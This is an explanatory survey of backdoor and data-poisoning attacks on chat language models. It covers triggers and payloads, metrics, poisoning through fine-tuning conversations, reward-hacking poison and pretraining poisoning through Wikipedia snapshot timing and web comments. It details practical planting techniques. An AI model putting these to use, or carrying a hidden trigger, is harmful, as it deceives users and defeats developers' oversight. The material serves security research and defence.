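# Backdoor attacks on chat language models that manipulate generated text

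## What a backdoor in a chat model is

A backdoor in a chat model is a hidden rule, learned in training, that changes what the model writes when a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in its input. Otherwise, the model writes normally. The trigger can be a word, a topic, a style, a position in the conversation, or a combination of these. The payload is what the model writes after the trigger appears. An attacker usually installs the backdoor by slipping poisoned examples, which are documents or conversations made for this purpose, into the training data.

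In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small open models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put a meaningless phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:", before the question and changed the reply to agree with the user. The trained models endorsed the user's wrong suggestion almost every time the phrase came before the question. They still answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, so testing them on ordinary questions would not reveal that the phrase existed.

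A payload need not be an error. Suppose an office-equipment retailer's support chatbot recommends one printer brand, Corvane, whenever a customer mentions the town of Eastmere (both names are invented). Each reply is plausible advice. Only the pattern across many replies is wrong, and no one will see it unless they think to sort the replies by town.

### How a chat model is made

A chat model is trained in stages, each with its own data. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages, explains that the resulting base model continues a text instead of answering it. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example replies. Preference training uses pairs of replies to push the model towards the one that people, or another model, rated higher. In reinforcement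 learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for the outcome, for instance when a program confirms that a mathematical answer is right.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for one model family. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, the first with 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics and code, and the second with up to 100 billion more to teach the model to handle long documents. For the version meant for ordinary chat, supervised fine-tuning used 2,152,112 prompts and preference training used 259,922. People outside the project wrote much of the training data. The fine-tuning set, for example, includes 302,406 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real users and chatbots. The team replaced replies by older models with replies by a newer one, GPT-4.1, so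 an attacker who had planted a conversation in such a collection could still have controlled the user's messages but not the replies.

After these stages, the model still only continues a sequence of tokens. A chat template, the fixed markup that turns a conversation into a single text, makes this look like dialogue. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates*, the software stores each message with its role (system, user or assistant) and content, and the template joins the messages in order with special markers between them. For many models, the template also adds a final marker that opens the assistant's reply. Two chat models built on the same base model can use different markers, and either would perform much worse with the other's.

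The model therefore receives the whole conversation again at every turn, a turn being one user message together with the reply. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, write the input at turn i as

h_i = (x_1, y_1, …, x_{i−1}, y_{i−1}, x_i),

where each x is a user message and each y a reply. A trigger can sit anywhere in h_i, including a message from many turns ago, and it can be spread over several messages.

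### The rule stated exactly

Let f(x | θ) be the reply of a model with weights θ to an input x. Let θ₀ be the weights of the clean model, the same model trained without the poisoned examples, and θ* those of the backdoored one. A function P(x) equals 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not; the notation comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. The attacker wants two things:

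- where P(x) = 0, f(x | θ*) is as good as f(x | θ₀) and looks like it;
- where P(x) = 1, f(x | θ*) falls in Y*, the set of replies that carry the payload.

In the simplest case, the attacker inserts a fixed string t into an ordinary input x, and the model gives its normal reply to x but the payload to x with t. Y* has to be a set because many differently worded replies can all recommend Corvane. Chat models usually pick their words partly at random, so each condition holds only with some probability. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) gives the matching training objective, in which one loss term preserves ordinary behaviour, another enforces the triggered behaviour, and a number λ sets the strength of the backdoor.

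Other attacks produce similar text by different means. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes untargeted poisoning, which lowers a model's overall accuracy, from targeted poisoning, which changes its output for chosen inputs, and treats backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning. A chatbot that pushed Corvane on every customer would be poisoned without having a backdoor, and the retailer could find out by reading a day's logs. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get around a model's restrictions, which requires no poisoned training. Prompt injection doesn't require it either. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, attributes prompt injection to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, which lets an attacker hide instructions in a web page the model will process. Deleting the page removes the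 effect, whereas a backdoor stays in the model's weights.

The categories can overlap in effect. If the payload is compliance with harmful requests, the trigger works as a jailbreak on any question, as NIST notes. The causes still differ, so the remedies do too.

The attacker doesn't always need to control a chat model's inputs to set off a backdoor, because ordinary users can do it unknowingly. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes backdoors that the attacker triggers from those that ordinary users trigger by writing common words, and in the second kind the users are the victims. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) similarly distinguishes an ally of the poisoner who types the trigger from an honest user who sets it off unknowingly. Customers in Eastmere, for example, will name their town unprompted, so whoever planted that rule needs no access to the chatbot after training.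 NIST's account fits chat models badly on this point. In its chapter on predictive models such as classifiers, backdoors are the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, which is true when someone must stick a label on a road sign.

### Who could plant one

Someone who publishes a web page has the least control. Anthropic points out that anyone can publish text online that may end up in pretraining data, but the publisher can't control whether a developer collects the page or what happens in the later stages. An attacker may be able to improve the odds when a dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses. According to NIST, they may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change the content served there.

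A data contributor supplies conversations or ratings directly, which brings them closer to the training stages that shape replies. *Mithridates* (2023) models this attacker. It treats moderation and per-source quotas as the main obstacles and assumes that the resources an attacker needs are roughly proportional to the amount of data compromised. Outside contractors who write fine-tuning data are in the same position, though Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, caution that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning web data.

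A supplier of training code can plant a backdoor without changing the stored dataset. NIST's examples are a modified random number generator and a modified third-party library. Such code could alter training data as it loads, so a model could have a backdoor even if the stored dataset passed inspection.

A fine-tuning service controls nearly everything about the model it returns. In the setting Gu and colleagues described in 2017, the customer specifies the network's architecture and keeps a private test set, while the trainer may add examples, change the learning rate or write the weights by hand. The only constraint is that the returned model must reach the customer's target accuracy on tests the trainer has never seen. A publisher of model files has the same freedom until release but no control afterwards, when people who download the model may train it further.

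Because of these differences, an experiment in which the attacker controls the whole training run shows what a fine-tuning service could do, but provides little evidence about what a blog author could do.

### From road signs to free text

Poisoning is older than modern neural networks; NIST dates the first attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Gu and colleagues brought the backdoor to neural networks. They imagined two networks, one doing the task and one detecting the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. The attacker cannot add a network to the customer's design, so a single network has to learn both jobs from poisoned training examples. Their first backdoored network misread handwritten digits when a small pattern appeared in the corner of the image. Their second mistook a stop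 sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note, and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. When they retrained a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average.

Research on text backdoors began with classifiers, mostly built on the language model BERT. According to Hao and colleagues, researchers moved from inserted words to more natural triggers and looked for backdoors that would survive a user's further training. The first attacks on instruction-following models, in 2023, still targeted classification tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable. Other attacks that year targeted the generated text itself. One group used a trigger scenario, which is a topic or situation that activates the backdoor without any fixed wording. Hao and colleagues then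 extended trigger scenarios to conversations of several turns.

The move from classifiers to free text made success harder to score, because someone must decide whether a reply belongs to Y* instead of checking for a fixed label such as "speed limit". Souly and colleagues chose payloads partly with this difficulty in mind. For a backdoor that produces gibberish, they measured perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are improbable, and treated a rise of more than 50 as noticeable degradation. For a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, they had GPT-4o judge each reply. Hao and colleagues used GPT-4 in the same way. With this method, the judge's mistakes affect the reported success rate. Anthropic adds that some payloads, including insecure code, can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning for the relevant task.

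Backdoors are also harder to search for in a chat model than in a digit classifier. With a digit classifier, a defender can check whether some small pattern forces each of the ten possible outputs. With a chat model, the defender knows neither the trigger nor the payload. Khilar's main test model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and splits "Quartz ledger:" into four of them, which leaves about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ candidate strings of that length. Trigger reconstruction, the attempt to work out an unknown trigger from a suspect model, therefore cannot test every candidate. If the trigger is a scenario rather than a specific string, there is no list of candidates to test.

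### Measuring a backdoor

Suppose the retailer fine-tuned its chatbot on 20,000 conversations, and an attacker wrote 100 of them. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data made up of these poisoned examples, here 0.5%. If there were 200,000 conversations, the same 100 poisoned examples would give a rate of 0.05%.

An auditor now asks the chatbot 1,200 questions about which printer to buy, and asks the same questions of a clean model trained without the 100 conversations.

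| Question mentions | Questions | Backdoored model recommends Corvane | Clean model recommends Corvane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmere | 200 | 184 (92%) | 46 (23%) |
| a neighbouring town | 200 | 66 (33%) | 46 (23%) |
| no town | 800 | 184 (23%) | 184 (23%) |

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model produces the payload. Here it is 184 of 200, or 92%. The clean model's base rate on the same questions is 46 of 200, or 23%, because Corvane makes decent printers and even a clean model sometimes recommends them. The backdoor accounts for the difference of 69 percentage points.

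The 92% means very little until we subtract the clean model's rate. If Corvane were the brand the retailer mainly stocks, the clean model might recommend it in 170 of the 200 cases, or 85%. The attack success rate would still be 92%, but the two models would differ by only 7 points, and with 200 questions chance alone can move such a difference by about 6 points either way. The largest possible difference also depends on the base rate. At 23%, even a perfect backdoor could add only 77 points. Of the 154 replies that would otherwise have recommended another brand or none, this backdoor switched 138 (90%) to Corvane.

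The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the complete trigger on which the payload appears anyway. Here it is 250 of 1,000, or 25%, but the clean model also produces the payload on 230 of 1,000, so the backdoor adds only 2 points. All of that increase comes from the neighbouring-town questions, where it is 10 points. An average over mostly unrelated questions would hide such leaks. Souly and colleagues test for them separately with near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally.

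The base rate can come from the same model without the trigger or from a clean model with it. Souly and colleagues used the first comparison, running the same poisoned model on 300 texts with and without the trigger. This works well for gibberish because a meaningless string gives a clean model little reason to write nonsense. It works less well when the trigger is a town. If Corvane had a repair shop in Eastmere, a clean model might well recommend the brand more often there, and comparing Eastmere questions with other questions on the suspect model alone would make good advice look like a backdoor. Comparing the suspect model's answers with a clean model's answers to the same Eastmere questions avoids this error, but someone who has only downloaded a model seldom has its clean counterpart.

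In some published tests, the clean model also produces the payload at a rate far from zero. Hao and colleagues tested two pairs of trigger scenarios, with 100 triggered conversations for each pair. With the first pair, the backdoored Vicuna-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, produced the payload in 94% of conversations and the clean version in 12%, so the backdoor added 82 percentage points. With the second pair, the rates were 93% and 3%, a difference of 90 points. The smaller TinyLlama produced the payload in 76% and 86% of conversations with the backdoor and in 18% and 8% without it, so the backdoor added 58 and 78 points.

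False triggers look rare where researchers have counted them. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports tests of backdoored models on 1,000 triggered and 5,000 general-purpose queries per configuration. The attack success rate exceeded 94% in every configuration. The payload also appeared on 0.8% to 1.2% of the general-purpose queries when the trigger was a single word, and on at most 0.3% when it combined two or more. At a rate of 1%, a service handling 10,000 conversations a day would produce about a hundred stray payloads, enough for an attentive owner to notice if the payload is conspicuous. However, general-purpose queries seldom resemble the trigger, so these figures probably understate how often a near miss would set off the backdoor.

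## Planting a backdoor through fine-tuning conversations

An attacker can plant a backdoor by contributing conversations to a supervised fine-tuning set, without access to the model or the training code. The developer's ordinary training installs the backdoor, because the model usually fits a mixture of clean and poisoned conversations better when its responses depend on the trigger.

### What the training loss rewards

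Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights θ to make the example replies more probable. For a conversation history h and an example reply y with tokens y_1, …, y_T, the loss is

ℓ(h, y; θ) = −Σ_t log p(y_t | h, y_1, …, y_{t−1}; θ).

The fine-tuning loss is close to zero when the model gives every token of the reply a probability near 1. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) compute the loss only on the assistant's tokens, which is a common choice. The model then uses the user's message, which usually contains the trigger, only as context for predicting the reply.

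Over n_c clean and n_p poisoned conversations, training minimises the average

J(θ) = [Σ_clean ℓ(h, y; θ) + Σ_poisoned ℓ(h*, y*; θ)] / (n_c + n_p),

where h* contains the trigger and y* carries the payload. Nothing in J marks a conversation as poisoned.

In the office-equipment retailer example, suppose 1,000 training conversations ask which printer to buy, and we count only whether each reply recommends Corvane. The 100 poisoned conversations mention Eastmere, and all of their replies recommend Corvane. The 900 clean ones mention no town and recommend it 207 times, or 23%. A model that ignores the town achieves its lowest average loss, 0.617, by recommending Corvane with probability 0.307, the share of all replies that recommend it. A model that uses the town can recommend Corvane with probability close to 1 when Eastmere is mentioned and 0.23 otherwise, which lowers the average loss to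 0.485.

During training, each poisoned conversation slightly raises the probability of Corvane, and each clean conversation that recommends another brand slightly lowers it. These changes largely cancel for features that both groups share, such as a question about printers. "Eastmere" occurs only in the poisoned conversations, so the increases tied to it accumulate.

This argument depends on the 900 clean conversations. Without them, "always recommend Corvane" and "recommend Corvane in Eastmere" both fit the remaining 100 perfectly, so the loss no longer differs between them.

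### Matched examples without the trigger

For this reason attackers include matched examples, conversations that resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger and have normal replies. Hao and colleagues mixed clean conversations into their training data so that the model would stay helpful on ordinary requests. When a trigger has several parts, attackers can also add examples that have normal replies and contain only some of the parts, a technique that Clarke and colleagues trace to 2021. *Textual Backdoor Attacks Can Be More Harmful via Two Simple Tricks* (2022) found that attacks grew stronger when the clean original of each poisoned example stayed in the training set.

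Without matched examples, the backdoor behaviour can also appear in conversations that lack the trigger. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, which tends to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects too. After 1,500 such examples with no trigger and no clean data, a judge model rated 19% to 25% of the replies to general questions as misaligned, compared with 4.8% for the original model. At this learning rate, adding a trigger to the examples did not confine the misbehaviour to triggered conversations, but adding both a trigger and clean data did. After training on 6,000 poisoned examples with a made-up tag as the trigger and 30,000 ordinary instruction examples without the tag, the rate was 39% to 44% when the tag was present and at most 3.6% when it was absent.

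Those 30,000 examples were general instruction data of the kind a developer would use anyway, so the attacker doesn't always have to write the matched examples.

### Triggers that fit in one message

A trigger can be any feature that the model can recognise and the clean conversations lack. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), a paper on poisoned code assistants, distinguishes fixed words and phrases from triggers whose syntactic form varies. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) adds stylistic triggers. Some attackers create these by having a language model rewrite text in a particular style.

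| Trigger | What someone reading the training data could notice | Who could set it off unknowingly |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word or string | The same odd text in many conversations | Almost nobody |
| Ordinary phrase or name | A familiar phrase that goes with one kind of reply too often | Anyone who uses the phrase |
| Sentence structure | A recurring grammatical pattern, with no words in common | Anyone who happens to build a sentence that way |
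| Style | A cluster of messages in one manner of writing | People who write that way, in nearly every message |
| Topic | Slanted replies on one subject, in any wording | Everyone who asks about the subject |

A rare string should be the easiest trigger to learn, because the same tokens appear in every poisoned example. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, used sequences of three Latin words to make its models switch language, though it planted them during pretraining rather than fine-tuning. When the trigger is a structure, style or topic, the model has to learn what differently worded messages have in common. Published success rates come from different models and payloads, so they don't show how much harder this is.

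How well a model learns a backdoor also depends on how the trigger relates to the payload. Clarke and colleagues trained one model to answer each of five user names in a different language. With names that suggest the language, such as Pierre for French, the model learned all five pairs, although its "Swahili" was repetitive text. With five common American names, it learned only German and French. In the financial-advice experiment, an open request for a malicious assistant in the system prompt worked better than the meaningless tag, reaching 49% to 54% with a quarter as many poisoned examples. A pairing of topics can also work in only one direction. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a forum post, describes a model that expressed more fondness for Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, but the reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger and fondness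 for Reagan as the payload, failed.

Hao and colleagues consider fixed words and sentences too conspicuous as triggers, especially when they are unrelated to the rest of the message. But they also point out that if the trigger is a topic, later training on clean conversations about that topic easily removes the backdoor.

Some recent attacks use triggers that ordinary queries already contain. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes several, with triggers that include a linguistic feature that occurs naturally in harmless questions, a request for a certain output length or language, and everyday words or common phrases. Someone inspecting such data has no odd string to find. However, these triggers also make the attack more exposed. If every request for a short answer sets off the payload, thousands of users will see it, so only a payload that looks like a normal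 reply could stay hidden for long.

### From one trigger phrase to several

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues first demonstrated such a backdoor in instruction-following models, using the ordinary phrase "James Bond" as the trigger. They fine-tuned T5 models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten classification datasets of about 500 examples each, half of them on sentiment and half on toxic language, and poisoned five of the ten. They aimed to make the model classify any text that mentioned "James Bond" as positive, including in thirteen tasks outside the training data.

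To choose the poisoned texts, they approximated the language model with a much simpler classifier that adds up one weight per phrase. If a text has the label "positive", mentions the trigger phrase x_T times and already looks positive with probability p, the gradient on the phrase's weight is

∂ℓ/∂w_T = −x_T(1 − p).

A text with one mention and p = 0.92 gives a gradient of −0.08, while one with three mentions and p = 0.22 gives −2.34, about 29 times as large. The most useful texts therefore repeat the phrase and are scored as negative by the model. Selecting such texts helped the backdoor spread, though not in every case. With 100 poisoned examples, randomly chosen texts did better than selected ones on the new sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%) but far worse on the new toxicity tasks (37.7% against 70.7%).

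With 100 poisoned examples carrying false labels, about 2% of the data, the three-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of negative texts containing the trigger phrase as positive. When every label was correct, leaving no errors for a human checker to find, the rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. Even a negative phrase, "this talentless actor", could become a trigger for positive classifications. The model learned the backdoor later than the ordinary tasks. After two of the ten passes through the data, its accuracy on those tasks was only 4.5% below its final level, but the attack success rate was just 21.4%.

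A second experiment came closer to free text. Wan and colleagues spread poisoned examples over some of 756 training tasks, with the trigger phrase as the reply, and measured performance on 119 new tasks. Scores on triggered inputs fell by 39.3 points on average. The models seldom repeated the phrase as trained. Their replies averaged two characters, so the attacker broke the model but did not control what it wrote. The attack did more damage when the poisoned examples covered more tasks. In one comparison, 756 poisoned examples in just two tasks lowered scores by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points that a clean model lost on the same inputs. The same number spread over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points.

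Wan and colleagues warned that larger models were easier to poison, but their results support this only for classification. In their second experiment, the smallest model lost more than the largest (36.9 points versus 25.0). Attackers gained control over what the model writes with virtual prompt injection, the 2023 attack that used a trigger scenario.

Two years later, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, used nearly the same setup to test whether several triggers would interfere with one another. They used three two-word names as triggers, with 150 poisoned examples for each (a poisoning rate of 3% per trigger), and trained three models of two to three billion parameters. Each trigger worked about as well alongside the others as it did alone. In Llama 3.2-3B, "James Bond" had an attack success rate of 89.5% alone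 and 88.2% with the others. A name pair that was never a trigger produced the target label about 20% of the time, so the backdoor accounted for roughly 70 percentage points of the success rate.

The team then chose triggers whose words lie close together in the model's embedding space, where words with similar uses have similar coordinates. These triggers reinforced one another:

| Input to Llama 3.2-3B | One trigger in training | Several similar triggers in training |
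|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| "James" alone | 42.7% | 70.9% |
| "James" and "Bond", 20 tokens apart | 43.7% | 86.4% |

Sivapiromrat and colleagues present this as a more robust attack, since the trigger survives changes of wording. By the measures used here, the same behavior also means a much higher false trigger rate. Anyone who writes "James" has a good chance of setting off the payload, which makes accidental discovery more likely. The training data had no examples that paired part of a trigger with a correct label, so nothing trained the models to respond only to the whole phrase. These results concern classification labels, and longer generated payloads may interfere with each other more.

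### When clean data strengthens the poison

In most earlier work, clean data left a backdoor's strength unchanged, weakened it or confined it to the trigger. In *Textual Backdoor Attacks Can Be More Harmful via Two Simple Tricks*, though, including the clean originals of the poisoned examples strengthened existing attacks. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned examples with little or no effect alone produced a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same kind. They named the effect homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

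| Training data | Payload | Poisoned examples only | Clean examples mixed in | Same mixture, no trigger in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Replies in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Bird names | 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Reward hacking | Misaligned replies | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Images of digits | Digit read as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The number-list experiment is the strangest because its poisoned examples contain no German. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such output if it starts from the same weights as the model that wrote it. Here, training a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists had no effect. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists written for other users without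 the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the mixture still gave 0%, so the extra training did not cause the effect. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data never gave more than 4%. When the researchers removed the names from every example, the effect vanished in all nine settings they tried.

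In the bird-name experiment, the poisoned replies were archaic names from an 1838 book and the clean ones were names still in use. Its persona rates are probably too high, because a person who checked 220 replies from the other model in the experiment, Gemma-3-4b-it, that the judge model had counted as showing a persona found a coherent one in only 55.5%.

The reward-hacking experiment matters most for safety. In its poisoned examples, an assistant games the stated grading criterion of a harmless task, for instance by filling a definition with keywords. Each example includes an inoculation prompt, a system prompt that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour. Developers use such prompts so that a model will associate the behaviour with the request and behave well when the request is absent. The clean examples are the model's own answers, from before fine-tuning, to other tasks in the same collection,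 under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

Every training set had 970 examples, and the judge model scored answers to 56 unrelated questions. With all 970 examples poisoned, about 7% of the answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, slightly more than the untrained model's 4.3%. With only 194 poisoned examples and 776 clean ones, the rate was about 16%. Every run took the same number of steps, so extra training can't explain the higher rate. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%. A system prompt similar to the inoculation prompt, but with no mention of grading, brought out part of the behaviour, at 9.5%.

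These rates come from each run's worst checkpoint, which inflates them a little. A model trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% by the same method. The increase from 7% to 16% is well beyond that, though the backdoor is still modest compared with the German one.

The kind of clean data made a large difference. The misalignment rate was 9.7% with general instructions in place of the matching answers, and 6.0% with mathematical word problems, which was no higher than with poison alone. In the number-list and bird-name experiments, general instruction data did not strengthen the poison's effect.

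### A small calculation

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression that has two inputs, the task (such as continuing number lists) and the trigger. Suppose each poisoned example shows one unit of the trait. The model splits this unit into a part it attributes to the task, b_task, and a part it attributes to the trigger, b_trig. When the clean examples share the task exactly, the split minimises

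n_p(1 − b_task − b_trig)² + n_c·b_task² + a·b_task² + c·b_trig².

The first term measures the misfit on poisoned examples, and the second measures the misfit on clean examples, which contain the task without the trait. The last two terms penalize departures from the original model. A network represents the kind of task much more strongly than a single name, so attaching the trait to the task takes a smaller change in the weights, and a is far smaller than c. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. Dividing a, c and all example counts by 50 gives the simpler values a = 1 and c = 30 without changing the answer.

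With 100 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the penalty is 1 for attributing the whole trait to the task and 30 for attributing it to the trigger. The best split is b_task = 0.96 and b_trig = 0.03. An ordinary chat doesn't contain the task, so almost none of the trait appears there, even when the user is called Michael. Adding 100 clean examples raises the penalty for attributing the whole trait to the task to 101, because each clean example contains the task without the trait. As a result, b_trig rises to 0.63.

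In general,

b_trig = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with the same task.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | q | Poisoning rate | b_trig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | – | 100% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1 | 4.8% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 200 | 1 | 4.8% | 0.24 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0 | 4.8% | 0.03 |

The last three rows have the same poisoning rate but very different outcomes, so judging a dataset also requires knowing how many poisoned examples it contains and how closely the clean data resembles them.

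Measurements inside the models agree with this account. Instructing Qwen3-8B to answer in German shifts its internal state by 736 units. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone shifted the state in that direction by 100 units for Michael and 51 for other users, too little to change the model's answers. Training on the mixture shifted it by 600 units for Michael, and the shift for other users was almost at right angles to the German direction.

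The regression also wrongly predicts that poison alone will never work and that more clean data of the same kind always helps. Gemma-3-4b-it learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. With 500 poisoned lists, going from 25,000 to 200,000 clean ones lowered the peak rate from between 10% and 24% to at most 2%, probably because most training batches then contained no poisoned example.

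Other experiments give conflicting results on whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. In pretraining, a near-constant number of poisoned documents can be enough, and Anthropic calls it unrealistic to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that the share matters in fine-tuning, where 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 and 6,000, both 40% poisoned. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models, mostly with a method that trains a small set of added weights, so their thresholds may not carry over to large models or to pretraining.

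It now looks unsafe to check a contributor's file by fine-tuning a model on that file alone and looking for bad behaviour. In the reward-hacking experiment, a developer using this test would have found bad behaviour at a rate of 7%, against a baseline of 4%, and might well have merged the file with the data that completes the backdoor. A developer can also create the same contrast without an attacker, by putting an inoculation prompt only on the bad examples. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising tags and templates that identify a source before combining datasets, but they have not tested whether this works.

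## Planting a backdoor through web text used in pretraining

An attacker who can't get conversations into a fine-tuning set can still publish text on the web and hope that it ends up in a pretraining corpus. This works only if a crawler visits the page, the text passes the developer's filters, and later training doesn't undo its effect on the model.

### From a web page to a training corpus

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could do this without having to guess which pages a crawler will visit.

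One method is to buy expired domains that appear in a dataset distributed as a list of web addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. Researchers searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already done this and found none. The method matters less for chat models, because their developers mostly take text from archives that publish saved copies of web pages.

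The other method targets such copies. Wikipedia releases a snapshot of its English edition twice a month, and developers train on the snapshot instead of the live site. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot catches a malicious edit first, the edit stays in that snapshot for good. Because the software copies articles in a fixed order, an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated the share of articles an attacker could alter by averaging, over all articles,

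(probability that nobody reverts the edit before the copy) × (1 if the edit precedes the copy, otherwise 0).

Editing earlier raises the second factor but lowers the first. With the best timing, the average was 6.5%. For 35 other languages, it ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were easier to poison than English. The team made no edits but worked from 18 months of edit history. They expect that blocks and limits on editing would keep a real attacker below these figures.

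The share of a corpus that an attacker could poison through Wikipedia depends on how much of the corpus comes from Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) puts Wikipedia's share at 4.3% for the first OLMo models and concludes that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the data through Wikipedia alone. That estimate is probably too high for newer corpora. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Poisoning the same 6.5% of Wikipedia would therefore affect about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3.

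Graf and colleagues looked instead at comment sections, which exist all over the web. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and replaced real comments in the stored copies with short questions and answers. They then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3. The chance that a comment ends up in the corpus is

P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

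An attacker would have to try commenting on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. This estimate understates the difficulty, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal, and Common Crawl had already collected all the sampled pages. The target of 250 also comes from an experiment in which poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas these comments averaged 37.5 words.

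The payload also affects whether the poison survives into the training data. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the poison from documents meant to teach a model to produce gibberish or repeat instructions, but about two-thirds of slanted claims survived. Text placed in online advertisements never reached the training data, because the text extracted from web pages doesn't include it.

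A filter that looks for the payload can also fail. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to give a secret reply to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. They used an optimisation method to construct other texts that had this effect, and these texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it, but an attacker could use the same technique.

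### Four attacks on models trained from scratch

Zhang and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data still affects a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then used clean data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training. An outside attacker wouldn't know the developer's chat template, so the poisoned documents imitated conversations in the templates of five other models.

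| Attack | Trigger | Intended effect | Result after both later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Random characters | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Prompt extraction | Yes | Repeats the text of its prompt | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written extraction request |
| Jailbreak | Yes | Complies with harmful requests | No consistent rise in unsafe replies |
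| Belief manipulation | None | Prefers one product, or a false fact | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Three of the four attacks persisted. An attack counted as persistent if the poisoned model still differed measurably from a clean one, even if the attack did not work reliably. The team tried smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish attack, where poisoning 0.001% of the tokens, or one million, was still enough at every model size. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

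The jailbreak result is harder to interpret. Earlier work had found that safety training failed to remove backdoors planted by fine-tuning. In this study, the trigger still changed the replies, but it often made them incoherent instead of harmful. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, trained on about 5% of the full OLMo data, were too weak to learn the pattern. So the failure doesn't show that safety training would remove such a backdoor from a more capable model.

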